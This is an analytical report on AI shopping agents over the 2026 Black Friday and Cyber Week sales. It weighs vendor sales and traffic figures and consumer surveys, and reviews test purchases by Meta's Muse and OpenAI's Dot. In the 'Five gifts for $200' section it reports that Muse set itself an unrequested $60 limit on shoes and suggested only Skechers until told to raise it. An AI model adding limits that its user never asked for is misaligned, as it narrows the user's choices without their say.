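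### Salesforce's influenced sales

The business software company Salesforce gave the largest holiday figure, forecasting that AI would influence $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide online sales during Cyber Week. The $75.8 billion is nearly 4,000 times what agents spent through Link over the Black Friday weekend, though Link's figure covers fewer days and only American customers.

A sale can be "influenced" by AI without an agent buying anything, for example when a customer uses a shop's own AI assistant to choose a jumper. Some reports blur this distinction. TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) said that AI agents could account for about a fifth of sales, which sounds as if the agents would place the orders.

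Salesforce credited AI with influencing $67 billion in 2025, so the forecast was for growth of about 13%, which doesn't suggest a sudden change. The 2025 figure was hard to check. TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) pointed out that little data from outside Salesforce supported it, and that Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers.

Salesforce had not released its final Cyber Week results when Digiday went to press, but it did publish partial ones. According to Sostav's *Шопинг-агенты тратят на покупки больше людей*, AI influenced 23% of orders on Thanksgiving, slightly more than the forecast share of sales.

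Its figures for growth in AI traffic vary between reports, possibly because they cover different periods. KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* gives a 67% increase for American sites on Black Friday. Sostav gives 75% for Thanksgiving. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) gives 123%, without a country or dates beside the number. TechRadar reported before Cyber Week that AI traffic had "more than doubled", so the 123% may come from that earlier period or from a longer one. Growth could be lower on the sales days if ordinary traffic and AI traffic had both already been high on the same days of 2025.

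### Why referral figures cannot confirm Cheq's

If a million people switched from asking ChatGPT for advice to sending Muse to shop for them, Cheq would count far more agentic traffic and Adobe would count fewer AI referrals. Adobe's numbers also don't show how many orders agents placed on their own, as Stefan Hamann, co-founder of the shop software company Shopware, pointed out in a commentary on the sales.

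The two could still overlap slightly. Etailment described Adobe's source as AI chats and AI browsers, and an agent following a link in an AI browser might look like a person clicking it. Those cases can't be subtracted because their share of visits hasn't been published.

The periods are also very different. The table converts each growth figure to the same 45 days that Cheq used, assuming steady growth.

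| Measure | Reported growth | Growth in 45 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, agents' purchases, month to 29 September | 38-fold | 234-fold |
| Cheq, agentic traffic, 45 days | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| Stripe, agents' spending, early September to mid-November | 80-fold | 14-fold |
| Forter, orders through stores' pages, 12 weeks (estimate) | 85-fold | 11-fold |
| Forter, all agentic orders, 12 weeks | 16-fold | 4.5-fold |
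| Forter, all agentic orders, one year | 197-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Shopify, orders from AI channels, one year | 6.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Adobe, AI referrals on Cyber Monday, one year | 1.9-fold | 1.1-fold |

At Adobe's annual growth rate, referrals would have grown by only about 8% in Cheq's 45-day period. This isn't evidence against Cheq's report, because referrals were already common in 2025 and consumer agents were not. For the same reason, even a sudden jump in referrals in September would barely help to test a claim about agents.

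### Agents' share of all sales

International Business Times reported that autonomous agents made less than 1% of transactions during the sales. The figure probably comes from Accertify, another fraud-prevention company. COINTURK reported that agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers Accertify examined but made well under 1% of all purchases. Greg Dukat, who runs Accertify, described adoption as very broad but shallow. The two figures are consistent because a retailer needs only one agent order to count toward the 55%.

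The consulting firm Bain & Company estimated more exactly that agents made 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide, or 0.2% by value, iProUP reported. If that 0.2% share applied to the $41.5 billion in American online sales from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, agents would have spent about $83 million. This is about four times Link's $20 million, which is plausible if Link handles only part of agents' purchases.

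Bain's percentages imply that an agent's average purchase is half the usual size, whereas Forter found it to be more than twice as large as usual. Bain may be counting smaller purchases that Forter doesn't see. Cryptocurrency payments are an extreme example of how small purchases can lower the average. According to COINTURK, the data firm Allium counted 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains in the third quarter, worth $3.7 million in total. They averaged about five cents each, so they are very unlikely to have been ordinary shopping. Including them would greatly raise agents' share of transactions but barely change their share of spending.

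A widely quoted forecast for the whole year is less reliable. Digiday reported that the research firm EMARKETER expected Americans to buy $1.44 billion of goods through "end-to-end agentic commerce" in 2026. That total would be plausible, at roughly 0.1% of online retail, but Link could account for only part of it. Even $5 million a day from September through December comes to about $600 million, and much of Link's spending is on travel.

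The forecasts for later years are questionable. They put growth at 10.6% in 2027 and 11% in 2028, but the total at $2.17 trillion in 2030. If "trillion" is a misprint for "billion", growth stays at 11% a year, which is very slow for a market in which Forter's orders grew 16-fold in 12 weeks.

The misprint could instead be in the earlier years. Digiday's series may describe all online retail, in which case the 2026 figure should be $1.44 trillion. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) forecasts that "AI-driven commerce" will grow from under $50 billion in 2026, roughly 3% of American e-commerce, to nearly $300 billion in 2030, or 15%. This implies that all American e-commerce will be worth about $2 trillion in 2030, close to Digiday's $2.17 trillion. Growth from $1.44 trillion to $2.17 trillion, about 11% a year, would also suit a large, established market. Until EMARKETER clarifies the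 figure, the $1.44 billion is weak evidence of what agents buy.

The share also varies widely between companies. Inc. Russia reported that agents ordered only around 500 of the about 320 million rides and deliveries Uber handled in the last week of October. That is one in 640,000. A person can order a car in a few taps, so an agent saves less time than it would in booking a holiday.

Some shops also make it hard for agents to buy. Hamann cited a test of 48 German online shops in which an AI agent got as far as choosing a payment method in only 21. Merchants surveyed by PYMNTS still expect rapid growth. On average, they predicted that agents would complete 13% of digital sales within two years, 65 times Bain's estimate of agents' current share by value.

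## What shoppers say and what a test purchase showed

About 8% of American shoppers have let an AI agent buy something for them, according to Salesforce. In other 2026 surveys, the share willing to do so ranged from 6% to 61%. Most of that spread comes from the wording, because "letting an agent buy" can mean approving every order or not seeing the order until the parcel arrives.

### Who has already bought through an agent

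Caila Schwartz, who studies shoppers for Salesforce, told KTVU that the company's 8% was the share who had used an agent to make a purchase on their behalf. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports that in the same survey, nearly 20% started their holiday shopping with AI tools and 31% had tried a personal agent. So only about a quarter of those who had tried an agent had let it buy something.

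The sample and dates behind the 8% are unclear. *Zakupy coraz częściej zaczynają się od pytania do AI* says Salesforce questioned 4,690 consumers for its *State of Commerce* report, but the 8% may come from another survey. If Salesforce collected the 8% figure before September, none of the buyers had used Muse.

The figure also looks rather high. If 200 million Americans shop online, 8% is 16 million people, but only about 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by late October. Many of the 16 million could have used another agent once, perhaps a year ago. Some may have misunderstood the question. GoCardless' *Black Friday* cites a YouGov survey in which 7% of British adults had bought something because an AI assistant recommended it. Such people might say yes when asked whether AI has made a purchase for them. If 4% of the people who had never bought through an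 agent wrongly said yes, the true share would be about 4%.

Research with AI is much more common. *Holiday retail predictions* (IT-Online, 2026) reports Salesforce's finding that half of shoppers use an AI assistant at some point when buying. It also splits the past year's use into third-party chat assistants (21%), assistants on social media (17%) and shops' own assistants (12%). These add up to 50%, which may be a coincidence, but if Salesforce got the total by adding them, it double-counted anyone who used two kinds of assistant.

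### Why surveys disagree about willingness

Much of the disagreement remains even when researchers ask the same people different questions. PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), commissioned by Visa, surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Exame's *Recusa de brasileiros a comprar com IA despenca* (2026) reports on a survey by the payments company Global Payments, which asked similar questions of more than 8,000 people in a different group of countries.

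| What people would let an agent do | Visa's survey | Global Payments' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Compare products or prices | 56% | 74% |
| Buy, if the person approves | 44% | 59% |
| Buy with no human involvement | 6% | 21% |

In both surveys, people are much less willing to use an agent as it gets closer to spending money on its own. The levels differ partly because of who is counted. Exame describes the Global Payments figures as shares of all consumers, but Valora Analitik's *¿Compraría con inteligencia artificial?* describes them as shares of people already willing to use agents. If the second description is right, the surveys are closer together, because only 45% of Americans were open to buying through an agent, and 21% of those would be about 9% of all Americans.

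The highest figure also comes from Visa's survey, in which 61% of respondents would let an agent order automatically under at least one of 11 conditions, such as free returns or a price below a set limit. Only 22% chose the most popular condition, a 24-hour cancellation window. Someone who would let an agent act alone only to get a rare item therefore counts towards the 61%, but probably not towards the 6% who would give it full autonomy.

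Okta, which sells login management software, asked people how likely they were to let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed. Digiday reported that 31% were very or rather likely to, 67% were unlikely to, and 41% would not do it at all. The article doesn't give the sample size or dates. Okta's 31% is about five times Visa's 6%, but being "rather likely" to skip a review is a weaker commitment than preferring full autonomy. The mix of respondents also affects the result, because 62% of early adopters were likely to skip the review. If early adopters made up a fifth of Okta's sample, the figure for everyone else would be about 23%.

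In a survey by Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, 16% of consumers were comfortable with an agent spending their money autonomously, even with permission, and 55% were not comfortable at all, according to The Paypers.

The marketing software company Klaviyo (2026) found that only 6% of respondents were comfortable using an agent to complete a purchase. Its announcement doesn't give the sample size or specify whether the shopper would approve the order first. Salesforce reports that a slightly larger share have already bought something this way. The two surveys probably reached different people, and some shoppers may have tried an agent without feeling comfortable.

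Muse asks for approval before it pays, so questions about unsupervised buying are a poor guide to demand for it. The figures for purchases with approval, 44% and 59%, are more relevant. But only 35% of people in Visa's survey would give an agent access to their saved payment details, so at least 9% would approve an agent's purchase but not let it use those details. A single-use card like Link's might suit them.

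Surveys also differ on how many shoppers trust AI's advice. Salesforce found that 74% trusted product recommendations from AI chat, while *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) cites a *Vogue Business* survey in which 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries. More than half of *Vogue Business*'s respondents had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty. Salesforce may have asked only people who get recommendations from AI, who would be more likely to trust them.

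What people say they will do is weaker evidence than what they say they have done, especially when they can't yet try the product. In GoCardless's survey, 13% of British adults thought they were likely to let AI make a payment within a year, but Muse isn't available in Britain. Checkout.com, another payments company, commissioned a survey of 12,005 adults in six countries from 2 to 9 March, six months before Muse's launch. According to Checkout.com's *消費者需求先行一步，AI 智能體電商的「信任基建」仍待補齊* (2026), 24% said they would never hand their shopping to AI. Some of them may change their minds once friends use an agent without trouble, while one wrong order may put off some people who are now willing.

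Most of these surveys come from companies that sell payments, security or marketing software. Those companies benefit when surveys find that people want agents but worry about safety.

### The 39% figure for China

Reuters, citing Global Payments, reported that 39% of shoppers in China had made purchases with AI agents, and contrasted this with Salesforce's figure of 8% for the United States. But Exame reported that 39% of Chinese respondents to Global Payments' survey would accept a purchase by AI only if they had to confirm it first. Either the two results happen to match or one of the articles misdescribes the figure.

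A result of 39% for past purchases isn't implausible. Global Payments asked about past use, and 23% of respondents in Singapore had already used agent shopping services, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *59%新加坡消费者接受AI代理购物*. People in China were also much more open to agent shopping than people in Singapore, though the published figures for China also vary. Exame reported 86% and Lianhe Zaobao reported 98%.

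Two companies asked the questions and may have defined an agent differently, so even if China's 39% is right, it doesn't show that Chinese shoppers are five times as likely as Americans to have bought through an agent. Singapore's 23% could include people who used an agent only to find or compare products, and the Chinese figure might too.

Answers differed by country within Visa's survey, where 31% of Americans said they would never let an agent order on its own, compared with 12% of Brazilians and 9% of people in the Emirates. International averages therefore probably overstate how willing Americans are, which matters here because all of Muse's users are in the United States and Canada.

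### How few buyers can produce heavy traffic

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that more than 25% of Muse's weekly users shop with it, Reuters reported. Shopping is the most common use, and purchases average $200, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* gives a different account of the same call, in which more than a quarter of users average purchases of over $200. If that meant a quarter of all 10 million users, they would have spent at least $500 million by the time of the call. The Link estimates in the previous section suggest that all agents together spent at most about $55 million through the wallet between Muse's launch and the call. Unless Muse's users mostly pay in other ways, Reuters' version is more believable.

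People can use Muse for shopping without buying anything. In October Muse had around 2.5 million daily users and 10 million who had set it up, so its number of weekly users must be somewhere in between. A quarter of them would be 600,000 to 2.5 million people shopping each week. Muse made an estimated 49,000 purchases through Link over the four days of the Black Friday weekend, a pace of about 86,000 a week. If nobody bought twice, 3% to 14% of the people shopping with Muse bought something through Link in a week, and that was at the busiest time of the year.

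Suppose 1,000 people use an agent in a week and 250 of them shop with it. Each asks the agent to watch a price, and it checks three product pages once a day, which adds up to 5,250 page requests over the week. If 20 people then buy, and each purchase needs two checkout pages, checkout accounts for 40 requests, or less than 1% of the total. Shops receive more than 260 product-page requests for every sale. Growth in this kind of traffic shows that people are giving agents tasks, but it doesn't show that many of them trust an agent with their money.

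Shoppers may also buy from a different shop than the ones the agent visited. More than half of the people who now use AI for research they once did on Amazon still buy on Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*. If Muse's users do the same, Amazon, which blocks Muse, gets orders that follow the agent's visits to other shops.

Salesforce's forecast that 20% of holiday shopping traffic would be non-human can't be compared directly with its 8%. IT-Online explains that the forecast includes programs that competitors use to copy prices rather than to buy.

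### Five gifts for $200

Reuters tested Muse between 9 and 20 November by giving it $200 to buy Christmas presents for five fictional relatives and telling it to have them delivered by 23 November. Muse asked about the recipients and the budget, suggested gifts, and sought approval before completing each purchase.

It bought five items within the budget: a decorative pillow from Lowe's for $32.64, Nike trainers from Dick's Sporting Goods for $68, headphones from Best Buy for $33.73, an educational sorting cube from the craft chain Michaels, and something from the cosmetics chain Sephora. Reuters doesn't give the last two prices, but together they must have cost $65.63 or less.

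Two of the five arrived on time and two came a day late. The fifth had not arrived when Reuters published its article on 30 November. Reuters doesn't say when Muse placed each order or what delivery date the shop promised, so Muse may not have caused the delays. With only five orders, the true on-time rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

Muse hit a dead end 11 times while finalising purchases. If each dead end was a separate attempt, it completed five out of 16, or 31%. But it bought a gift for each of five relatives, which most customers would probably count as a complete success apart from the late deliveries. The success rate per attempt can be low even when an agent buys everything it was asked to, because it can try another shop after a failure.

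The most puzzling failure was at Ulta, another cosmetics chain. Ulta is a Meta partner, which means it has worked with Meta on a software connection that lets Muse make purchases. Muse tried and failed three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set there, then turned to Sephora, which is also a partner. Ulta said its automated security had blocked some of Muse's requests. Meta called it "inaccurate" that Ulta was blocking the agent.

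Both companies could be partly right. Ulta may have no policy against Muse while its security software still blocks individual requests that look suspicious. Muse may also have used Ulta's ordinary web pages for part of the purchase instead of the partner connection. Neither company has publicly explained which requests failed, so it's unclear from the test who needs to fix the problem.

Some other failures had clearer causes. Muse linked to a $17 cube toy and $19.99 T-shirts at Kohl's but couldn't buy them, because Kohl's doesn't support purchases by outside agents. It also couldn't get past Walmart's login, and Meta confirmed that customers have to sign in to their Walmart accounts themselves. A regular Walmart customer might do that in a few seconds, so the test may slightly understate how well Muse works for households that already use these shops. Muse also couldn't browse Target's website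 for ideas.

Shops' barriers can't explain why Muse at first suggested only Skechers. It had set itself a $60 limit for athletic shoes, but Nike and Adidas both sell plenty of shoes below that price. Muse offered those brands only after Reuters told it to raise the limit.

The test showed that Muse can buy ordinary goods from several large American shops, with a person approving each purchase. It can't establish how often Muse fails, because one tester with one budget and one shopping list isn't a fair sample of what people ask for. It also doesn't show whether Muse saves time, because Reuters didn't have a person shop from the same list. Reuters didn't test OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents.

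### Other trials

PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* describes an earlier trial that went worse, in which Muse had trouble with all three basic errands it was given during its launch week. The testers had to share credentials through a secure link and connect apps one at a time, and a checkout still didn't go through, but the AI's reasoning wasn't the problem. Muse seems to have been better at finishing purchases by November, but the errands were different, so the two tests don't measure its progress.

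Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a more controlled test that the advertising group Dentsu ran around Black Friday. Dentsu gave Muse and OpenAI's Dot a credit card and the same tasks. Each had to make 12 purchases of toys, running gear and kitchen appliances at Walmart, Target, Best Buy and Amazon. The spending limit was $80 for toys and $150 for shoes and for appliances. Anthropic's Claude wrote the brief and monitored both agents.

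The agents placed 22 orders for a total of $1,845.64. If each purchase was a separate order, they completed 22 out of 24. That rate isn't really comparable with Muse's much lower five out of 16 attempts for Reuters, because Dentsu's figure counts completed missions and probably leaves out failed attempts along the way.

The agents also needed human help. The bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu cleared them by hand. If all four were among the 22 completed orders and would otherwise have failed, the agents would have completed only 18 of 24. Dot also sent Daniel Knauf, the Dentsu executive who described the study, more than 100 messages in a week, which he called "a lot of nagging". That is about nine messages per order if Dot placed half the orders.

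Dentsu's test offers direct evidence of how agents can generate traffic without sales. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests, so a company counting requests there would have recorded 158 and no purchases. Another let through only three of nearly 150. Together, the two retailers blocked about 300 requests, or roughly 14 for every order the agents placed in the whole test.

Muse again considered very few products. In eight of the ten missions where Dentsu didn't name a brand, it looked at only one product, and Dot averaged fewer than two. That fits the Skechers episode and Andreessen Horowitz's finding that Muse opens about three product pages when it uses a browser. Its heavy traffic is therefore more likely to come from many errands, repeated checks and failed attempts than from careful comparison within each errand. Muse also waited until Black Friday to buy and paid $14.32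 more than it would have midweek.
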